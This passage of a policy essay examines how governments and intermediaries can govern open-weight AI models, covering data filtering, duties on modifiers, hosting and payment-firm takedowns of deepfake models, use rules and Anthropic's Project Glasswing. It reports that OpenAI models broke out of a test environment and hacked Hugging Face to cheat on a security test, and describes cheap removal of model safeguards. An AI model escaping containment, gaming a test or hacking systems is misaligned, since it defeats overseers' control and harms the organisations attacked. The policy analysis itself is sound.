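Researchers are trying to improve the method. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens, because discarding whole documents also loses good text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge while training a model with 1 billion parameters. Restoring that knowledge took more than 20 times as much training text as after filtering alone. If that factor carried over to the *Deep Ignorance* models, which nobody has tested, a $50 attack would cost about $1,000. Another method confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the weights, so the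 developer can delete that part before publication and keep the complete model for vetted users. Researchers have so far shown this only at small scale.

All of this concerns specialised knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. Hacking ability is probably harder to filter out, because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Z.ai titled its announcement of GLM-5.3 "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities".

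Filtering costs so little that a regulator could reasonably require it for the most dangerous biology. A model's green rating should depend on how it performs after a serious attempt to restore what the filter removed, not on filtering alone.

### Duties on people who modify a published model

The developer's tests cannot anticipate everything others will do with the weights. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, note that the hosting site Hugging Face held over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Modification can add abilities as well as remove safeguards. They cite research in which most of the techniques studied improved a model more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Such retraining typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

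Lawmakers could hold the original developer responsible for reducing the risks from modified versions of its model. It might have to vet customers, watch how they modify the model and cut off those who make it dangerous. A company that lets customers modify a hosted model can do all three, but Williams and colleagues accept that many such duties are impractical for open weights. The developer of an open-weight model can still test likely modifications before publication, leave a margin of safety for those it did not foresee, and warn users which changes are dangerous.

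A second option is to put duties on the people who modify the model, so that an authority can act against them directly. But there are a great many of them, and some are tiny firms that might give up or ignore the law. Williams and colleagues would cover only people who modify an already regulated model and who either knowingly alter its safeguards significantly or have some other reason to think the change could create an unacceptable risk. Those covered would have to register and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that they had added new protections.

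This test covers someone who strips out a model's safeguards in a few minutes, using too little computation to meet the EU's threshold for modifiers. If a software firm trains a published model on clinic letters and unintentionally weakens the safeguards, as training on harmless data sometimes does, the firm would have no duties unless it had reason to suspect a problem. Someone who removes the safeguards on purpose and posts the result under a false name would clearly have duties, but officials might never identify that person.

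The remaining option is voluntary guidance and liability. Courts can order people to pay for harm they cause through carelessness, including kinds of harm that lawmakers did not foresee. But a victim would have to prove that a particular modification was careless and caused the damage. Liability also does little to deter anyone who is anonymous or has no money.

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for everyone, a duty on original developers to consider how their models could be modified, and duties on some modifiers if harm continues. In early 2025 they found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, perhaps because the cause is hard to prove. Waiting for evidence makes sense for small accidents, which officials can learn from, but is a poor plan for a rare attack that kills many people.

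### Scoring the duties and spotting failure

| Question | Large developers within reach of the law | People who modify published weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What event triggers the duty, and who answers for it? | Holds. A company above the threshold answers for its conduct even if it releases nothing. | Partly. A known firm can answer, but an anonymous uploader will not. |
| 2. Can people get the technology without that event? | Partly. They can download models from small or foreign developers. | Fails. Anyone with the weights can modify them, often cheaply. |
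| 3. Can an authority see the event and act in time? | Partly. Officials can demand tests before publication, but need inspections to find models the company does not report. | Fails for private changes. Officials can see only versions that people post. |
| 4. Can anyone undo the release? | Fails once the weights are out, so the duties have to come first. | Fails. Other people can copy a modified version too. |
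| 5. Who is still covered if determined users go round, and do they cause the harm? | Partly. The rule covers the most capable developers, but an attacker can use somebody else's model. | Unknown. Few verified cases connect harm to a modification. |

Regulators can look for signs of failure without relying on what developers tell them. If independent testers retrain a published model and it does much better at a dangerous task than the developer's worst-case test suggested, that test was too weak. If a regulator first learns of a major new ability from a journalist, the developer's reports are leaving something out. Developers may also move research into affiliates just under the threshold, or give every model a green rating. Regulators should worry most if the best downloadable models come from developers the law doesn't cover, because then even perfect compliance would hardly change what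 an attacker can get.

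## Control through hosting sites, cloud services and payment firms

Most people reach a published model through a company other than its developer. They download it from a hosting site, run it on rented machines or pay for an app built on it, and each of these companies can refuse to serve them. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) suggested that hosting sites could act as a "regulatory access point". They also warned that models are among the hardest things platforms have ever had to moderate, because a model can contain harmful content and also be used as a tool for almost anything.

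### What each intermediary can refuse

A hosting site such as Hugging Face or Civitai can delete a model's page, which stops new downloads from that site. A cloud firm can drop a customer, as the computing company OctoML did with Civitai in December 2023. OctoML ended its service days after reporters showed people were using the site to make images that might count as child sexual abuse material, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*.

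An app store can remove an app, but people can still download the model's weights, as they could after Italy banned DeepSeek's app. A payment firm can stop handling a site's card sales. This doesn't affect the model itself, but a site that depends on subscriptions has to meet the firm's demands. A procurement ban forbids a government's own agencies, and sometimes its contractors, to buy or use a model. It is easy to enforce because agencies control their own computers, but it doesn't restrict anyone else.

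Intermediaries can't rely on developers' licences when deciding what to refuse, so a host needs its own rules or a law. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face. Only 21.2 percent came with an acceptable-use policy, and 61.4 percent had permissive licences, which leave little room to restrict use.

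### How image models escaped the limits of hosted ones

AI-made sexual images of real people are the best test of these controls so far, because intermediaries have acted against such images and researchers have measured some of the results.

OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 as a hosted model. The company filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked requests that were explicit or named celebrities, and suspended suspicious users. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that anyone had used DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of particular people on a large scale. In August 2022, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, along with a filter that users could switch off by editing the code. Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data for version 2, but people kept building on version 1, which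 they already had. Kamachee and colleagues later found 37,075 sexual variants of version 1 on Civitai and 186 of version 2.

Most variants that depict a particular person are small add-on files that adjust a base model to reproduce that person's face and body. Making one can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai by the end of 2024. People had downloaded them 14.9 million times in about two years. Of the 2,083 such variants they examined more closely on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96 percent depicted women.

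Download counts don't measure how many images people made, and some people surely wanted harmless pictures. Only 14.5 percent of the Celebrity models were tagged "sexy", but uploaders had a reason to hide a sexual purpose because Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people on its pages. The rule covered only the pictures on display, not what a model could make, so a model with modest sample pictures complied.

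Hosted models can also be misused. Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's model Grok made up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour, many showing people who had not consented. Because xAI hosted the model, it could at least tighten the limits afterwards.

### Payment firms and Civitai in 2025

Civitai sold memberships and an on-site currency for generating images, so it depended on card payments. In April 2025, under pressure from payment firms, it banned several kinds of extreme sexual content. It also made content depicting real people harder to find and stopped creators from earning money on it, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported.

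These changes did not satisfy the payment firms. Civitai lost its card processor and paused card payments from 23 May (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). The same month, it banned all models designed to reproduce real people, citing both the payment firms and new laws in America and Europe (404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). A rival site, Tensor.Art, then restricted pornographic and celebrity models for the same reason (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*).

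The payment firms achieved in weeks what Civitai's critics had sought for more than a year. The firms didn't need a court order or proof that a particular model had hurt anyone. They would not have had this influence over a site that sold nothing.

The US Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them promptly on notice. It does not regulate the models used to make them. An Arkansas law passed in April 2025 goes further, allowing the state's attorney general to sue the developer or provider of an image generator that someone used to make deepfakes, if the generator lacked reasonable safeguards. In March 2025, the British regulator Ofcom began enforcing duties on websites to assess and reduce illegal content.

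### What fell and what moved

Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it deleted their models, and its users copied them in that time. More than 5,000 reappeared on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face prohibits sexual content made without consent, but Kamachee and colleagues report that some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests.

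Civitai once hosted more than 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's author page for Emanuel Maiberg, who covered the site. The known re-uploads to Hugging Face amount to about a tenth of that number. The rest may have become harder to find, but some went elsewhere.

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight hosting sites for image models whose makers advertised uses that the sites prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947, mostly for making sexual content or copying other people's characters. Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025, but new uploads of this kind to the site hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. The day after the rule change, a large number of models from Civitai appeared on another of the eight sites, an archive with no published content rules. By May 2026, Civitai had removed 997 of the archive's 8,318 models from its own site, but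 all 997 were still available through the archive. Only 935 of the models in the study depicted real people, so the figures provide little evidence about the ban on such models.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos from a board on the forum 4chan over 41 days in early 2026. Of the AI models for making sexual content that members linked to, 98.7 percent were on a single archive, and the original host had deleted 63 percent of those at least once. A few skilled members make images for others on request, and the most active one produced 780 items. Making the models harder to find therefore does not stop people who can ask a skilled member to make the images for them.

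Deleting AI models made to depict particular people is also becoming less useful, because newer video models can animate a single photograph. Removing a celebrity's model also doesn't protect people who are not celebrities, and they were depicted in 55.8 percent of the material Cui and colleagues collected.

The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025. A week later MrDeepfakes, a leading site for deepfake pornography, closed because a service provider had cut it off. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines how these events affected posts on three other forums. For each forum, the researchers estimated how posting in the deepfake section would have changed without the events, using a weighted mix of the forum's other pornographic sections that had followed the same trend beforehand.

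Posts rose above the estimate on all three sites, by about 3,294 a week on the 4chan board and by 737 and 103 in the deepfake or AI sections of the other two. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity moved instead of shrinking. But MrDeepfakes had recorded 48,734 posts in about seven years, or some 134 a week, so its former members could hardly account for most of the increase. Better image and video tools may explain more of it, since they would have raised activity in the deepfake sections and not in the others. Posts on one forum had also begun to rise in March, before either event, and the 4chan result had a one in ten chance of arising by accident.

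None of these studies counted the people who gave up. Kamachee and colleagues think there are many, because a large share of offenders are teenagers with little skill. They cite research on film and music piracy, which found that removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent. But someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal substitute to buy, as a would-be film pirate does, and may keep looking. Websites that make such images from an uploaded photograph charge as little as six cents, so in addition to hosts removing the models, payment firms would have to cut off those websites.

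### Would a ban push a dangerous model out of ordinary use?

MacCarthy argues that a ban would drive a model out of ordinary use. That depends on hosting sites and cloud firms dropping the model. If they did, the surviving copies would matter less because few businesses would build on them.

Civitai's experience supports this for mainstream firms. It also shows that MacCarthy goes too far in arguing that attackers would have to get the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on a big company's servers. MacCarthy accepts that American law cannot easily reach foreign hosts and users, and wants an agreement with China to cover them. The two countries' police already cooperate against child abuse networks and scam centres. MacCarthy thinks the threat of exclusion from the American market would give the United States leverage.

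An incident at Hugging Face in July 2026 supports Peng's objection that a ban would stop only people who obey the law. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on a security test. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intrusion with leading hosted models, but this meant sending them real attack commands, and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. The model worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and no sensitive data was sent outside the company.

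A ban on Chinese open-weight models would have taken away the victim's best tool. That is a good argument against banning models by nationality, which MacCarthy also opposes. It is a weaker argument against banning particular models that have failed a test, especially if security teams could apply for an exemption. Hosted providers could also solve part of the problem by giving vetted investigators a version that does not refuse their requests.

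### The July 2026 dispute over Chinese models

The argument became urgent after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and additions to the Entity List were possible. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance.

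The Entity List and financial sanctions would have different effects. The Entity List restricts what companies may supply to a listed firm, such as chips, but does not stop Americans from downloading what the firm publishes. The Commerce Department put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on the list in January 2025, and Hugging Face could still use the company's GLM-5.2 model a year and a half later. Financial sanctions would probably frighten hosting sites into removing a company's models. But a court might then have to decide whether a free file that anyone can copy is still the company's property. The sanctions on Tornado Cash failed in court over a similar question.

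On 24 July technology companies published a letter urging the U.S. government to avoid premature restrictions on open weights. Microsoft, which hosts the letter, counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Nvidia, Meta and Google, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The signatories argued that organisations can adapt a downloaded model without the cost of training their own, and can keep control of their data. They conceded that developers may have little oversight once the weights are released.

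Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, and Microsoft and Google rent out machines to run them on. On the other side, leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months, a source close to the administration told Axios, according to Uren.

*Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported that Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July under terms that let people anywhere, including the United States, use, copy, modify and distribute them. No general ban on downloading has followed. In November the administration instead restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips. In early December Americans could still download Moonshot's newest model, K3.1 Pro.

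### Mirrors, mistaken removals and speech law

Wang and colleagues recommend that hosts share digital fingerprints of the models they remove, so that other hosts can block the same files. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the whole file. It matches only exact copies, so anyone who knows about the system can get around it by changing one weight.

The archive is vulnerable because it mostly links to files hosted elsewhere. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the linked files to Hugging Face, where only 424 accounts had uploaded them. Hugging Face could make a good part of the archive's files unavailable by removing what those accounts uploaded. The uploaders could then move to a foreign host or share files directly with one another, as Grokster's users did. File size would slow them down only a little. At 100 megabits a second, the 4-bit version of K3 takes about 31 hours to download.

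Intermediaries also remove things they should leave alone. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* describes how payment firms pushed lawful work off the games site Itch.io. When people reviewed a sample of labels from Wang and colleagues' AI classifier, about 12 percent were wrong, so a host that deleted models based on those labels would punish many innocent uploaders. Kamachee and colleagues note that a model needs much the same abilities to make abusive sexual images as to make sexual images of consenting adults, which the law may protect.

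The US First Amendment restricts the government but not private companies, so Civitai may delete any model from its site. If Congress ordered Hugging Face to delete one, the company could argue, as Bernstein and Junger did about encryption code, that the order suppresses publication. The government's best precedent is probably the TikTok case of January 2025, in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred app stores and hosting firms from distributing the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. But the court relied on the risk that China would collect Americans' data, and a model that runs on the user's own machine doesn't have to send data to anyone.

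Officials can't avoid First Amendment limits by privately coercing payment firms. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a case about a regulator's pressure on insurers, the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech for them.

### Scoring the intermediaries and spotting failure

The third column assumes that Congress has banned a model because of its hacking ability.

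| Question | Sexual images of real people | A banned model that is good at hacking | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What event triggers the duty, and who answers for it? | Partly. Platforms must remove images on notice, but few laws cover the models. | Holds for American hosts and cloud firms. | Uploads move to sites with no office or sales in the country. |
| 2. Can people get the technology without that event? | Fails for anyone who knows the archive or a forum. Others have to search. | Fails. An attacker needs one copy from anywhere. | Testers with no special knowledge find a removed model within minutes. |
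| 3. Can an authority see the event and act in time? | Partly. Hosts can check uploads, but some models stayed up for months. | Partly. Hosts can see public uploads but not private transfers. | Journalists and victims find most of the models before the hosts do. |
| 4. Can anyone undo the release? | Fails. Removal stops new downloads from one site and leaves the copies. | Fails. | The same files return under new names. |
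| 5. Who is still covered if determined users go round, and do they cause the harm? | Partly. Many offenders are unskilled teenagers, but skilled forum members will do the work for them. | Fails. Companies and security teams obey, and attackers keep their copies. | Victims' reports keep rising, or defenders lose a tool that attackers still use. |

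## Rules on use, and preparing for capabilities that will spread

Deleting a model from a hosting site doesn't remove the copies that criminal groups already have. Lawmakers can still regulate what people do with a model, and governments and companies can help the likely victims prepare. Neither approach depends on a release, because both apply whether someone bought, downloaded or stole the model.

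### The case for regulating use

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal emails an employee to trick them into giving away a password. The criminal could ask a model to collect what the employee has posted online and write a persuasive email that mentions it. Marketing departments make much the same requests. Only the criminal's plan makes the work harmful, and the requests don't reveal it. Email filters, browsers that warn about fake websites and staff training work against the attack whichever model wrote the email.

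Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, wants the law to place duties on whoever controls each decision. In *Responsibility follows control*, he compares this with road safety. Manufacturers certify their cars, drivers pass a test, and in many American states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone. With AI, the developer would be responsible for testing and release, the company that builds a product with the model would be responsible for what the model can access and do, and the user would be responsible for deliberate misuse. Suppose a clinic connects a downloaded model to its prescription system. A rule on use could require a doctor to approve every change, and it would bind the clinic even if the model's developer was in Beijing and ignored the regulator.

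Narayanan and Kapoor mainly favour resilience, the capacity of a system to take a shock and keep working. They reject what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences and bans on open weights. Those policies can fail all at once if weights leak or training suddenly gets cheaper, and a government that relied on them would have little else in place. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they estimate that nonproliferation can delay the spread of powerful AI by a few months at most.

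They also object to the loss of liberty. They consider a government intervention more "extraordinary" if it acts on harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic seems to meet all three criteria.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best historical evidence is the fuzzer, a program that feeds unusual input to other software until something breaks. For years, fuzzers have been far better than people at finding some kinds of flaw, and anyone can download one. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because a company can test its own code more deeply than an outsider can. They admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that 15-year-olds once brought down leading shopping and search sites. The comparison is weakened by the fact that a skilled person usually has to turn a fuzzer's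 finding into an attack, while the newest models can both find the flaw and write the attack.

### When punishment comes too late

Most rules on use depend on catching people after they break them. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour regulating large developers as companies, note that identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material are already illegal. So another law against using AI for these crimes might change little.

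Suppose a ransomware gang that targets hospitals thinks the police have a 2 percent chance of catching it, and the sentence is ten years. The expected penalty is about ten weeks in prison. Doubling the sentence adds only ten more weeks, while a successful attack might bring in millions. The police also have less evidence if the gang runs an AI model on its own machine. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* makes the same point about weapons of mass destruction.

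Punishment also works poorly for rare, very large harms. Lawmakers can improve a rule on loan decisions as complaints come in, because each bad decision harms one applicant and a court can order compensation. They can't learn that way from an attack that happens once and kills thousands of people, and no offender could compensate the victims. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list uncertainty about causes among the limits of liability.

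Buytaert accepts that release could be the last moment when anyone controls a model that makes catastrophe much easier. He would let a government block publication if it had clear evidence both that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous. The second condition is hard for one country to meet while developers elsewhere publish models that are as good or better.

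A law can require likely targets of an attack, such as power companies, to install security updates, keep backups and practise restoring them. Regulators can enforce these duties without identifying the model or the attacker, who may be impossible to find.

### Adaptation buffers

Preparation takes time, and the lag between hosted and open-weight models provides some. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this lag an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The buffer starts when people can see from leading models what attackers will soon be able to do, and it ends when models with that ability are widely available. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already urged governments to reduce the harm from a given ability at a given level of spread, as well as controlling the spread.

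Toner argues that a government can watch the most advanced AI by concentrating on the few developers with the largest computing clusters. But to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, from terrorists, it has to control more people and machines every year as the ability gets cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

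Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access to a new ability, which Toner supports for limited periods. Researchers can lengthen it by getting better at predicting which dangerous abilities are coming, so that defenders start earlier. Her suggestions for using the time include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building defensive tools with the best available models, and planning how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack. For biology, she suggests stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease monitoring and developing vaccines that work against many related viruses. She describes these suggestions as a sketch and says she is not an expert in either field.

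Toner acknowledges that this could fail if progress is so fast that several threats arrive together, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Her argument covers only misuse by people, and she is less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

### What Project Glasswing found, and who was left out

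Anthropic tried to use such a buffer in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and the company expected others to match it soon. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company gave selected defenders access instead of releasing the model. These were 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

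Companies that make operational technology, the systems that run equipment such as pumps and power lines, complained that they were left out of the first round of early access, according to Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026). Hackers often target this equipment. CEPS objected that early access went to firms already large enough to get a place.

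Partners also could not share their findings outside the programme. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic loosened this rule in May, while a Democratic congressman and others were arguing that secrecy put smaller organisations at a disadvantage. Partners could then warn regulators, industry groups and the public if they followed the usual rules for disclosing flaws. Large American banks passed findings on to community and regional banks, according to a later Quartz report (2026).

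On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the project, including some in power, water and healthcare. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. The project's roughly 200 partners are at most 0.1% of that number. The comparison is a little unfair, because one repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs the update. It is fairer for a water company with its own old and unusual system that no partner will ever examine.

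Anthropic later found ways to help defenders without handing over the strongest model. From August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive the results, but could not use the model directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). In October, Anthropic offered vetted security teams three levels of access. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that, on a test of 50 hacking tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 blocked 46 at the level meant for defensive work and none at the level for people authorised to test systems by attacking them. For customers outside the programme, it blocked all 50.

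### How much Glasswing's partners and volunteers fixed

Finding flaws turned out to be the easy part. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May progress report, states that partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. By October, the company had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds found between April and July.

Companies that own their code can repair it quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, who must first check whether a report is correct. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average counted only flaws patched by May, so it leaves out the slower repairs.

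By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 97, according to Cloud Security Alliance (2026). By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629. The share patched had doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, but the number of unpatched flaws had roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers patched about 100 a month over that period. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived.

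That estimate is probably too gloomy, because some reports are wrong or trivial and Anthropic may not notice every patch. The security company VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Cornelißen explains in *Glasswing* (2026) that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have published a repair, whether or not they replied to the report. Neither figure includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft made to their own products, which outsiders can't count. The public figures therefore cover the part of Glasswing where repairs were likely to be slowest.

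Many of the flaws may also matter less than Anthropic suggested. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude called 91.5 percent critical or high in severity, but the maintainers agreed on only 51.3 percent. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data for many other products, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as low in severity, and had not yet assessed the other nine.

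VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could credit Anthropic with finding. This could mean that the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that maintainers fixed them in time. VulnCheck sells data on flaws and Anthropic sells the model that finds them, so each has a reason to prefer its own interpretation. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that the company asked people to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic has since published more, but nobody outside the company can yet say how many attacks Glasswing prevented.

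### How long defenders are exposed

A simple formula shows how much defenders gain from a longer lag, earlier access or faster repairs. Let *a* be the number of months between an ability's first appearance and a defender's access to it, *D* the number of months the defender then needs to fix the weakness, and *L* the lag in months before an open-weight model has the same ability. The defender is exposed for max(0, *a* + *D* − *L*) months, where "max" means that a negative answer counts as zero.

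The table uses an illustrative *D* of nine months, because nobody has measured how long a typical organisation takes to find, repair, test and install everything it needs. The two values of *a* roughly match Glasswing's first partners, who had access from the start, and those who joined in June. The lags of four and seven months are the ends of the range that the UK AI Security Institute measured for hacking.

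| | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access at once (*a* = 0) | 0 + 9 − 4 = 5 months exposed | 0 + 9 − 7 = 2 months | 0 + 9 − 10 = −1, so none |
| Access after two months (*a* = 2) | 2 + 9 − 4 = 7 months exposed | 2 + 9 − 7 = 4 months | 2 + 9 − 10 = 1 month |

Three extra months of lag usually reduce a defender's exposure by three months. But when the lag grows from seven months to ten, a defender with immediate access saves only two months, because it finishes its work before the ten months are up. Giving the later group access two months sooner reduces its exposure by up to two months, and making repairs three months faster reduces exposure as much as three extra months of lag. Neither earlier access nor faster repair requires a government to stop anyone from publishing a model.

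A delay can also be wasted. If a developer withholds a model from everybody for three more months, and this delays open-weight imitations by three months too, *L* and *a* in the formula both rise by three, so a school without early access is exposed for just as long as before. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3, mtslive raised this worry in *Moonshot's Red Queen*, asking whether a scheme like Glasswing that might work for 100 companies could work for 10,000.

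K3 was well behind Mythos Preview at hacking, but Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closer about five months after Glasswing began. The organisations that joined Glasswing in June therefore had roughly three months to use their access before a comparable open-weight model arrived. Most of the world's water companies had no access.

### Three assumptions behind the formula

The formula gives one date for everyone. Suppose three hospitals get access at the same time but need 3, 9 and 15 months for repairs, an average of nine. With a lag of seven months, the formula gives 2 months of exposure for the average repair time. The hospitals are actually exposed for 0, 2 and 8 months, an average of 3.3, because the fast hospital's spare time doesn't help the slow one. With a lag of ten months, the formula gives zero, but average exposure is still 1.7 months, all of it at the slowest hospital. Help for the slowest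 defenders can therefore matter more than the average suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point when they call Glasswing important but insufficient, and want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses.

It also assumes that defenders can finish fixing flaws. A better model may find flaws that the last one missed, and programmers keep writing new code, some of it with AI that adds more flaws. Some devices never receive updates because their maker has closed or their owner has forgotten them. For these, *D* has no end, so three more months of lag only postpone the exposure. Replacing them or disconnecting them from the internet would do more good.

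The third assumption is that attackers wait for open weights. A government with its own advanced model doesn't have to, and neither does a criminal who steals weights or gets around a hosted model's safeguards. For defenders facing such attackers, *L* may be close to zero. Repairs also give attackers clues, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. But defenders may also have more time than the assumption implies, because an attacker needs time to learn to use a new model and may prefer to use a stolen password, which still works as well as before.

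Despite these problems, the formula is useful for comparing policies. It is a poor way to predict when an organisation will be safe.

### Why biological defences take longer

A software company can write one repair and send it to a billion machines overnight, though persuading the machines' owners to install it takes longer. A vaccine has to go through trials, then factories have to make a dose for each person, and people have to agree to take it. Suppose the necessary biological defences take four years, so *D* is 48 months. Even with immediate access, exposure lasts 44 months with a lag of four months and 41 with a lag of seven, so the three extra months of lag would remove only about 7 percent of the exposure.

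Some biological defences, such as buying masks, are faster, but even rules take time. The White House's screening policy for synthetic DNA needs no new vaccine or factory, yet it takes full effect almost a year after publication.

Models also give defenders less direct help against pathogens than against software flaws. A model that can find a flaw in a program can often help repair it, but a model that helps someone make a pathogen does not also produce a treatment. Toner thought the buffer for helping novices make known pathogens had already begun when she wrote, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving such help.

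Narayanan and Kapoor would control the later steps of an attack, since a would-be attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. They propose better screening of DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and having trusted experts try to get past these controls. Such controls can stay in place for decades, so unlike repairs, they do not have to be finished within the lag. But they can fail too, and the remaining defences may then take years to arrive. That makes the case for withholding a dangerous ability stronger in biology than in hacking, provided that the delay lasts for years, since a few months would help very little.

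### Why governments neglect preparation

Governments have done little to build resilience, despite its many advantages. Narayanan and Kapoor blame the number of people who have to cooperate. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to share information, and thousands of hospitals and local governments have to do the work. In contrast, the president's officials can issue an order to one AI company on their own. Such an order also places the burden on the company that created the risk, which many people find fairer.

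This is a serious weakness in their case, because a plan that needs competent government at every level may not be feasible in the months before a model spreads. Rule designers can narrow the task by starting with organisations that already answer to a regulator, such as banks, hospitals and power companies. The regulator could set deadlines for serious repairs and pay for help where an organisation can't afford it, since deadlines without money would mostly lead to fines for poor hospitals.

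### Scoring use rules and preparation

The last column covers duties on likely targets, such as a requirement that hospitals install security updates. Glasswing was voluntary, so it imposed no such duty.

| Question | Rules on harmful use | Duties to prepare for attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What event triggers the duty, and who answers for it? | Holds for a known firm, which answers for what it does with a model. Fails for an attacker nobody can trace. | Holds for regulated organisations. Volunteers who maintain free software owe nobody a repair. |
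| 2. Can people get the technology without that event? | Partly. The rule covers every copy, but people can use one in secret. | Holds. The defence works however the attacker got the model. |
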